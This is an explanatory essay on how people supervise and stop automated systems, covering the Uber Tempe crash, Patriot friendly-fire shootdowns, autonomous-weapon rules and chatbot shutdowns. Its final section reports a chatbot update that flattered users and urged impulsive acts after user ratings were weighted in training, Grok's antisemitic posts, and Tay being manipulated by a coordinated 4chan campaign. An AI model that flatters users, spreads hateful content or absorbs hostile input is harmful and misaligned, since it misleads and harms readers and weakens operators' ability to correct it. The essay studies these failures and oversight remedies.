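Human involvement can still improve results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites work by Shao and colleagues in which people and agents working together performed better, with both real and simulated users. This does not contradict the poor results on hidden defects, because a person may improve most of an agent's work and still miss its worst mistake.

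There is little evidence on how people supervise agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines how developers supervise software agents, describes most earlier work as either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks in controlled studies. People in those studies probably expect to find errors, whereas a supervisor at work has usually seen the system succeed many times.

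### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

| Seconds before impact | What the automated system did | What the operator did |
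| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.0 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "other" and "vehicle", and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in its lane, and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
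| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began to hold back braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Had her eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Steered left |
| 0 | – | Hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds later |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but did not correctly predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

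Uber held back the braking because it feared that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit of about 0.7 g, the system waited one second. During that second, the system could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but she got no audible warning that the wait had begun. If braking within the limit still could not prevent the crash after that second, the system was not designed to brake hard to make the crash less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. The operator was therefore the main safeguard in an emergency.

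She was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Once she looked up, she began to steer in about a second, much faster than the average driver in the simulator studies. Nearly all her delay came before she noticed Herzberg, and the alert sounded too late for anyone to act on it.

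The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, and concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The average take-over time of 2.72 seconds falls within that range, so some attentive operators might have stopped in time and others not. Even a late response would have helped, because each second of full braking would have slowed the car by about 20 mph.

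In *Death By Uber Part 2*, Marc Green disputes a similar finding by the Tempe police. Among other criticisms, he argues that they wrongly applied data on normal drivers to people who supervise self-driving cars. His objection doesn't change the NTSB's calculation of how much time was available, but it is a reason to be less confident that an attentive supervisor would have used that time well.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, or poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two operators to one, and supervisors rarely watched the camera recordings.

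Uber knew that pedestrians sometimes crossed mid-block. Its operators had met them and its training covered them, but it relied on a person to deal with the danger. A single crash can't show how often such reliance fails, and this operator may have been unusually distracted. But Uber had a camera pointed at her and could have found out how distracted she was.

### How much better supervision helps

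Engineers can reply that many of these supervisors were poorly trained or equipped. Skitka tested part of this reply in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Some received the usual instructions, some were told they must check every instruction from the aid, and some were taught about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction from the aid. The table compares her results with those of Zhang and colleagues.

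| Measure | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Teaching people about automation bias (Skitka) | Followed 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions, against 3.84 with the usual training. No effect on missed events |
| Telling people that they must check, or displaying "Verify" (Skitka) | No significant effect |
| Adding a second person (Skitka) | No significant effect |
| Having taken over once before (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.0 second faster |
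| Driving without a handheld device (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.3 seconds faster |
| Using sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.4 seconds faster, based on five or fewer studies |

Saving a second matters on the road, because a car at 45 mph travels about 20 metres in that time. Teaching students about automation bias cut their commission errors by a third, but they still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. None of Skitka's measures reduced omission errors. An alert can't easily reduce them either because, like a drill, it covers only faults whose symptoms someone foresaw. People who rely on the alert may also check less for themselves, as Skitka's students apparently did.

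The second person may have failed to help because Skitka's co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, and because people often make less effort when they share a task. A second person with nothing to do except watch might have helped more. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and added a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, although vigilance declines within half an hour. The NTSB thought the changes to supervision began to address the problem, but it gave no measurements of their effect.

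Giving a supervisor more to do has mixed results. In some experiments described by the National Academies, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed a fair number of signals throughout. In others, extra mental work helped only up to a rather low level and then made performance worse. Bainbridge doubted the old remedy of having operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Thorough practice looks more promising, though it requires a known signal. In one experiment, participants who had practised a detection task over several hundred trials, until it was nearly automatic, performed steadily for the whole session.

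### What a supervisor can be relied on to do

A supervisor with less than a second to act can do almost nothing. A driver who is awake and has free hands can usually take one practised action, such as braking, when given a clear alarm and about ten seconds. Ten seconds is a rough figure from simulators, and it allows little extra time for drivers who are asleep or confused. A supervisor who has to notice the danger without an alarm is less reliable, especially after the first half hour of an uneventful watch.

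Operators need time to understand an unfamiliar fault. Bainbridge thought they could shut down a plant by hand if it could safely be left for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

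Extra time helps much less when there is no warning of the fault. Skitka's students noticed 59 per cent of the events that their aid did not flag, so they were useful as a backup but not as the only one. A person could spend a whole day reviewing an agent's code and still approve a hidden defect if none of the tests they ran revealed it.

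## Can an operator stop an autonomous weapon before it strikes wrongly?

Soldiers running a missile defence battery may have about a minute to decide whether to fire. That is more time than most drivers have when they must take over from a self-driving car, but the soldiers must judge from a symbol on a screen whether an object many kilometres away is an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft.

### Where a person can step in

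Militaries call an attack on a target an engagement. It usually has five stages.

| Stage | What happens | What a person can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Sensors pick up an object | Switch the weapon off or point it elsewhere |
| Classify | Software or a person decides what the object probably is | Correct the classification |
| Select | Software or a person chooses the object as a target | Veto the attack |
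| Fire | The weapon sets off towards the target | Abort the attack |
| Impact | The weapon hits something | Nothing for this target, but a ceasefire may protect others |

A veto keeps the weapon from firing, while an abort stops an attack that has begun, for example by making a missile destroy itself in flight. A loitering drone goes through the stages in a different order, because its crew launches it before it has found a target. The crew can also recall the drone until it starts its final dive, if they can still reach it by radio.

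The US Army's Patriot air defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator vetoes the launch. Operators can abort a missile in flight in either mode (Hawley, 2017). In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. Hawley's main criticism is that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, because it gives operators few points at which they can influence how the system chooses and engages targets.

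### The Tornado

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them.

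The computer classified objects partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent.

The crew then sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. Coalition aircraft could also answer a simpler, unencrypted query, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and knew little about which aircraft were nearby.

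The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. FlightGlobal reported that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time. They fired, as the rules on self-defence allowed, and killed both airmen. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. They had enough time to avoid the mistake, but they had learned in training to engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

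Waiting must also have seemed dangerous. Suppose a missile would kill ten soldiers and shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill two people. If the crew had to choose at once and valued every life equally, they would minimise expected deaths by firing unless they were more than 83 per cent sure the object was friendly. The people a defensive weapon protects may die if its crew vetoes it, whereas a company only loses some business when an operator stops its chatbot. But this crew did not have to choose at once, and could have spent part of the minute checking whether the object still behaved like a missile.

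### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. They had batteries put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Patriot could still choose targets but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference led the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

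The official account differs. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises an inquiry by US Central Command, which ran the war. The inquiry found that two batteries and the command centre had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, and that the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The investigators may have counted the order to ready the launchers as an order to fire because it caused them to fire. If Hawley is right, the officer never decided to attack, and the safeguard that commanders had added after the first shootdown contributed to the second.

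Central Command also found that the matching reports had made all three groups increasingly confident. If each group had a 10 per cent chance of making this mistake, independently of the others, all three would make it only once in a thousand cases. But if the same false signal misled them all, or if they relied on one another's reports, their agreement was much weaker evidence that they were right.

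#### Could the officer have aborted?

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement after the launch, because it believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

A missile crew has very little time to abort after firing. FlightGlobal put the Tornado 25 kilometres from the battery that hit it. A missile that averages one kilometre a second covers that distance in 25 seconds. Within that time, the crew would have to doubt a decision they had just made, usually without any new information.

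An officer may fail to order a halt even after a clear warning. In December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet, and someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the Navy's finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. An order could no longer have saved the jet, but it might have protected other aircraft.

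### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, also found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they had been sent to defend. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. Yet two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were attacks on friends. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called this rate unacceptable. Both figures are correct, because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. If there are N friendly flights, each with a probability q of coming under attack by mistake, and M real engagements, then on average

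share of engagements against friends ≈ Nq / (Nq + M)

With N = 41,000, q = 1/20,500 and M = 9, this gives 2/11. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles, with the same q, the share would have been about 1 per cent. Using the same weapon with the same settings can therefore be reasonable in a heavy attack but reckless in a light one. The Defense Science Board similarly thought that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, and recommended more operator control.

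The average also combines two kinds of target with different results. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles, and the only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado. A commander could have kept the automatic defence against ballistic missiles and required confirmation before firing at anything else. This would have given the Tornado a better chance but would not have helped White, whose aircraft was near a false ballistic missile track.

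### What changed after the deaths

Hawley warned the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 paper, after anecdotal reports of close calls in the Gulf War. The shootdowns in Iraq still surprised the crews and their commanders. A senior member of the Army's investigating team later told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot there.

After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each shot. This protected aircraft, but Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to obtain permission. The decision in effect took Patriot out of the war, and the coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot protected.

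The Army later added checks on decisions to engage, included cases like these in its training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every crew test their aircraft's identification system with a controller after take-off, and that a cockpit warning alert them to any failure. These measures would have given the Tornado's crew a chance to discover the fault before coming within range of the battery.

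Hawley was still dissatisfied in 2017. Training was not much longer than before, and crews changed jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script. He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

### When nobody can reach the weapon

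The Patriot crews at least had a connection to their weapons. In July 2026, a Russian drone that reportedly had no link to an operator killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. If so, nobody could have called off the attack after launch, even if they had seen the drone approach and known the people below were civilians. Ukraine has reportedly tested fully autonomous drones of its own.

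A drone without a link to its operator may fly to coordinates that a person has chosen, or it may search for a target. If it flies to coordinates, a person can check the place before launch, though people may have moved there by the time the drone arrives. If it searches, the person approves only a description, such as "armoured vehicle", and the software determines after launch what fits that description.

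Both sides in Ukraine jam radio signals heavily. A jammer can cut off the camera picture the operator needs to spot a wrong target, the command link needed to call off the strike, or both. Engineers and commanders therefore have to decide before launch what the drone will do if it loses contact. It might return home, crash in an empty field, continue to a target someone has already approved, or choose a target itself.

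When a drone loses contact with its operator, returning home is usually safest for civilians, but it lets the enemy defeat the drone with a jammer. Militaries therefore have a strong reason to build drones that continue their missions without contact, and more jamming strengthens that reason. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that jammers cannot affect. The cable preserves the operator's control, but it can break and it limits the drone's range.

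Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, yet hardly anyone considers every shell a runaway weapon. Rejecting all weapons that can't be stopped after launch would rule out most ammunition. The relevant difference between a shell and an autonomous weapon is how much the weapon still has to decide after the last moment a person can intervene. A shell lands within a minute or two near a point that a person chose, while a searching drone may select its target an hour after launch.

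The table applies the five conditions for a protective stop to the three cases, using Hawley's account of the F/A-18.

| Condition | Tornado | F/A-18 | Drone with no link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone sees the behaviour | Yes, on a screen | Yes, on a screen | Perhaps, but nobody who can stop it |
| They recognise it as wrong | No | No | Perhaps |
| They have the authority and the will to stop it | Authority, but no wish to stop | Authority, but no wish to stop | The unit that launched it has authority |
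| The command works | Nobody tried | Nobody tried, and an order to prepare caused a launch | No |
| The stop takes effect in time | Probably, if they had waited | Possibly, if they had aborted at once | No |

On the capability reading, Patriot was acceptable both times, because the crews could have stopped it. The event and failure readings do not rule it out either, because nobody tried to stop it. Patriot's crews had controls that a drone without a link lacks, but they did not know they needed to use them.

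### Limits that commanders set before launch

If nobody can intervene during an attack, civilians depend on the limits people set beforehand. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021), which promotes respect for the laws of war, recommended limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation, and the situations in which anyone may use it.

A simple model shows how such limits work. Suppose a drone searches a strip 200 metres wide, flying at 30 metres a second for ten minutes. It covers 3.6 square kilometres. If there are five civilian vehicles per square kilometre, it passes 18. If its software mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones, the expected number of mistakes is 0.18.

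| Limit | Expected mistakes |
| --- | --- |
| None of those below | 0.18 |
| Search for five minutes instead of ten | 0.09 |
| Search only where there is one civilian vehicle per square kilometre | 0.036 |
| Attack only a type of target for which the software mistakes 0.1 per cent of civilian vehicles | 0.018 |
| All three together | 0.0018 |

Together, the limits reduce the expected number of mistakes a hundredfold without anyone watching the drone. However, they depend on what the commander knows. If a convoy of refugees enters the area after launch, the estimate of one vehicle per square kilometre no longer holds. The software may also repeat a mistake, for instance by identifying a common model of local bus as a troop carrier. A limit on the number of attacks would then matter most, because it would keep the drone from attacking one bus after another.

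#### Which targets?

The ICRC wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A tank almost always remains a military object, so the limit reduces the need for a recall. An operator may still need to recall the weapon, however, because a tank's crew may be trying to surrender.

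The ICRC also wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a serious risk of unlawful attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A soldier who raises his hands to surrender becomes protected within a second, and someone has to notice and call off the attack. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire the weapons.

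The ICRC (2026) describes a two-tier approach that would prohibit the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. A Patriot battery that intercepts missiles could remain lawful under these proposals, but a drone that hunts infantry could not.

### What the Pentagon requires

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designers to ensure that the people who command and operate an autonomous weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the circumstances, so a commander may exercise it mainly by choosing where and when to use the weapon.

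The directive also requires a weapon to complete engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues. A jammed drone can't get that input, so it would have to end the engagement.

This rule is useful for failures that the weapon can detect. A drone can detect that its time has run out or, if its navigation works, that it has left its area. It can't easily detect that the object it is attacking is not what the commander intended. Both Patriot missiles struck within a plausible time and place, so such a rule would probably not have stopped either.

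Under the directive's definition, operators of supervised autonomous weapons must be able to end engagements before "unacceptable levels of damage" occur, but the definition does not quantify unacceptable damage. A single wrong interception might kill two airmen, and a drone attack on a crowd might kill dozens. In both cases, the first strike could already be unacceptable. If so, a weapon whose operator can stop only the second strike would not meet the definition.

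General wording of this kind has had little effect before. Hawley recalls that the US military had long required "positive human control" of automated air defence without clearly defining it. Developers and users confidently said they met the requirement, even if this meant little more than having somebody at the control station.

### The case for supervised autonomy

The best argument for autonomous defence is speed, because operators who have to approve each interception may be overwhelmed if dozens of missiles arrive together. Hawley criticises the Army but thinks such saturation attacks clearly require a high level of automation. He warns that crews can trust a system too little as well as too much. An operator who keeps interrupting a good system may let through a missile that the system would have hit.

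This argument is strongest for objects that are plainly missiles and leave no time for discussion. It is weaker for attacks on buildings or vehicles, where the attacker can often choose the moment. An army that sends out a drone to search for targets isn't under the same pressure as a crew with a missile coming towards them, unless the target is about to fire.

Supporters also argue that autonomy makes attacks more precise. If jamming cuts a remotely piloted drone off from its operator in its final seconds, it may crash into whatever is below, while a drone that can guide itself may still hit the tank its operator chose. The United States has argued at the UN talks that autonomous systems could reduce the need to shoot immediately in self-defence. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado had their own lives to protect, but a robot with no crew can wait to see whether an approaching object is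 hostile.

Precision does not help if the weapon has the wrong target, though. The missile that killed White hit its target directly, as designed. Better guidance reduces misses, but both shootdowns began with a false classification. Self-guidance in the last seconds is therefore easier to justify when a person has already identified the target than when the software has to find one.

Of the reasons for autonomy, the need to operate without a communications link is the hardest to reconcile with supervision. A military can reasonably say it needs weapons that work under jamming, but it can't also promise that someone will supervise them while they are out of contact. It has to justify those weapons by their targets, their limits and their performance in tests. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive addressed part of this difficulty by barring semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft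 from choosing new targets when they lost communications.

### The critics' case

Critics doubt that armies will keep such limits in a long war. The ICRC (2026) warns of a trend towards looser limits on where autonomous weapons may be used and against what. A commander whose drones return without finding a target will be tempted to let them search longer, over a larger area, for more kinds of target. Each change may look small, but the risks multiply. In the model above, doubling each of the search time, the density of civilian vehicles and the error rate would produce eight times as many mistakes.

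Some people object even to autonomous weapons that would make few mistakes. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, complained in August that the UN talks had come to focus so much on compliance with international law that states might neglect the broader importance of human control. On this view, letting software select people to kill is wrong even if it selects lawfully, so evidence that the weapons make fewer mistakes would not answer the objection. People who judge weapons only by the deaths they cause may prefer an accurate autonomous weapon to a frightened soldier.

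Few critics want a person to approve every missile interception, and few governments openly defend a weapon whose effects nobody can predict. The two sides disagree mainly about weapons that attack people, and about whether the existing laws of war are enough.

### The UN talks

States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, prepared draft rules between 2024 and 2026. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, counts a weapon as autonomous even if someone has set the target's characteristics beforehand. On a plain reading, it also covers Patriot in automatic mode, although it leaves room to exclude some types of system.

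The draft covers control before and during use. It prohibits use if nobody can anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. It asks states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself. Under the draft, weapons should not significantly change their own mission settings without human intervention.

The draft calls on states to ensure that people can deactivate the weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy or deactivate themselves. The "and/or" means that a drone nobody can contact could comply if it had a self-destruct timer. Allowing this makes some sense because a timer works under jamming and a radio command does not. But a timer ends the attack at a preset time, so it can't stop the attack early if a school bus appears. The draft also mostly uses "should" for these measures, which is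 weaker than an obligation.

By July 2026, the group's draft no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and it did not ban targeting people. The ICRC objected to both omissions but considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. It particularly valued the detailed measures on human judgement and control, and the requirement to test weapons in realistic and varied conditions.

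The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes it as heavily watered down. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye wanted the report's references to control to be understood as not requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Supporters of supervised autonomy could argue that Patriot does not need such control either, and the argument would have some merit in a saturation attack. But Türkiye's reading could also allow a drone that nobody can control once it is in the air.

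#### The November review conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Most wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covered the weapons. Since the CCW decides by consensus, either country could block a treaty.

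Løvold followed the last night of talks. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

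States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere. Schwarz and Dorsey see political momentum in the UN General Assembly, where 156 states voted in November 2025 for a resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons. Such a treaty could ban weapons that target people, and it would not need Russian or American consent. But it would bind only the states that joined. Russia would almost certainly stay out, so the treaty would not directly restrain the drones that Russia sends to Zaporizhzhia.

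## What does shutting down a speech system stop?

Shutting down a speech system prevents only the messages it has not yet sent. A Patriot crew may have 25 seconds to abort a missile in flight, but a chatbot's reply has usually reached its reader before any operator sees it. Total harm is r × T + U. A quicker stop reduces r × T, the number of bad messages, while U covers what readers have already believed, done or passed on.

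### How speech differs from other actions

Copies of a message can remain after the original is deleted. In March 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages on Twitter. The company quickly deleted most of them, but Dazed published screenshots of some of the worst. How many people see such copies depends partly on how platforms rank posts, which the chatbot's maker usually doesn't control.

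A single model can also hold a huge number of conversations at once. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. A fault that harmed one user in a thousand would have harmed 500,000 people, but a single correction would have reached all of them.

People often disagree about whether a message is wrong, whereas almost everyone agrees that shooting down a friendly aircraft is a mistake. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stopped a series of antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), some users then complained that the company had lobotomised Grok and wanted the old behaviour back. Users can also miss a system for better reasons. Fortune reported that early in 2026 some people who feared losing OpenAI's model GPT-4o were building their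 own versions.

### Where a company can intervene

| Intervention | What it stops | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter messages before anyone reads them | Messages the filter recognises as bad | Messages it misses |
| End a conversation | Further replies in that conversation | All other conversations, and usually the user's next one |
| Withdraw or restrict a feature | One function, such as making images | The rest of the service |
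| Roll back the model | Behaviour that came with the new version | Faults the old version already had |
| Suspend the service | All new messages from that service | Old messages, copies and other services that use the same model |

Only the filter can prevent harm from a message that the system has already written. The other interventions affect later messages.

A company can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions it adds to every conversation. This is quicker than replacing the model, but it can do as much harm as good.

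Either the user or the system can end a conversation. In October 2026, Anthropic banned systematic and needless cruelty towards its AI models, and its chatbot Claude may end the conversation if a user persists, according to 24 Канал's *Добирайте слова* (2026). The rule is about how people treat the model, but a company could use the same mechanism to end a conversation that is harming the user.

Restricting a feature helps only if the restriction keeps out the people who misuse it. In January 2026, after people used Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent, xAI limited the image tool to paying users. Ajder, an expert, told Fortune (2026) that this was a "blunt instrument", since anyone could buy a month's subscription. Grok reportedly produced more than a million sexualised images, some involving minors, according to OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid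 Lax Safety Controls* (2026).

A rollback works only on copies that the company runs. If OpenAI had let people download GPT-4o, it could not have withdrawn a faulty version from their computers. Roetzer raised this problem in an article by the Marketing AI Institute.

### Tay's sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in conversation. Tay imitated a teenage girl and learned from the people who wrote to it. A few hours later, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), a post on the message board 4chan urged users to flood Tay with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Many exploited a function that made Tay repeat whatever they told it. Tay also learned some of this language and used it unprompted, so switching off the function would probably not have been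 enough to stop it.

Tay sent more than 95,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about 99 a minute. If each tweet took five seconds to review, nine people working at once could have checked every tweet before it appeared. Microsoft could have afforded this for an experiment. It would be unworkable for ChatGPT, because if each of its 500 million weekly users received ten replies a week, about 41,000 people would have to be reviewing at any moment, working at the same speed.

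Tay signed off just after midnight on 24 March with a tweet about needing sleep. *Microsoft Silences Its Tay AI Chatbot After Racist Rants* (Hernandez, 2016) reports Microsoft's statement that, within Tay's first 24 hours, it had become aware of a coordinated effort to abuse the chatbot. Microsoft did not say exactly when, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay in shutting Tay down came before the first warning.

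A week after shutting Tay down, Microsoft accidentally turned the account back on while repairing the chatbot, and Tay sent the same tweet to hundreds of people, according to NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter*. Microsoft then stopped it again.

The attack was foreseeable. The game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of online abuse, argued at the time that anyone releasing a bot on Twitter should have planned for it. Another company, Pandorabots, had found a defence. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, says in Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* that its bots can remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor has to approve anything they retain for all users. 4chan users tried several times to corrupt the company's chatbot Mitsuku and failed. Kunze has an interest in praising her own product,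 but the design lets a person stop what one user teaches the bot from spreading to others, without shutting the bot down.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, more worryingly, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains candidly how this happened.

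OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had limited flattery.

An invented example shows how a change in weights can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for popularity, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80 per cent of the total and popularity for the rest, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If quality counts for only 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even if nobody asked for flattery.

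#### The testers' doubts

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not specifically mention flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, yet none of its release tests measured it. The company put the users' ratings ahead of the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

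The users' ratings were poor evidence of whether the update was too flattering, because a flattering model pleases the people who rate it. Suppose testers think there is a 10 per cent chance that an update is too flattering. If users would like a sound update 80 per cent of the time and a flattering one 90 per cent of the time, a good result in the user test raises that chance to about 11 per cent, so it should have made OpenAI very slightly more worried.

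#### The stop

OpenAI finished the release on Friday and monitored how people used the model for the next two days. By Sunday, it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The prompt change came more than three days after the release began, and the rollback ended after about five days.

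OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to hold back a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and user tests looked good. That promise lowers the amount of evidence a worried tester needs, much as OpenAI's later 30-minute rule does for staff who respond to alerts. The company admitted that it could not predict every problem and that real-world use would help it find subtle ones, so users will still encounter some faults before the company does.

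### Grok's posts in July 2025

Grok replies to people on the social network X who write "@grok" in a post. According to the account xAI (2025) published four days after the shutdown, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025 accidentally restored a set of instructions that the company had retired. The update changed the code around the bot but not the model itself.

The company's engineers later experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. One line encouraged Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human in an engaging way. Matching the tone of a friendly thread is harmless, but Grok also matched the tone of hateful ones and praised Hitler. Engadget reports that Grok made some of its Nazi references without any prompting, and those are harder to explain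 as tone matching.

Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 p.m. The whole delay was a little over 16 hours. If they noticed between 6 a.m. and noon, stopping the replies took three to nine hours, or 20 to 57 per cent of the delay. Grok kept posting while they investigated the cause, although a company can suspend a bot's replies before it knows why they are wrong.

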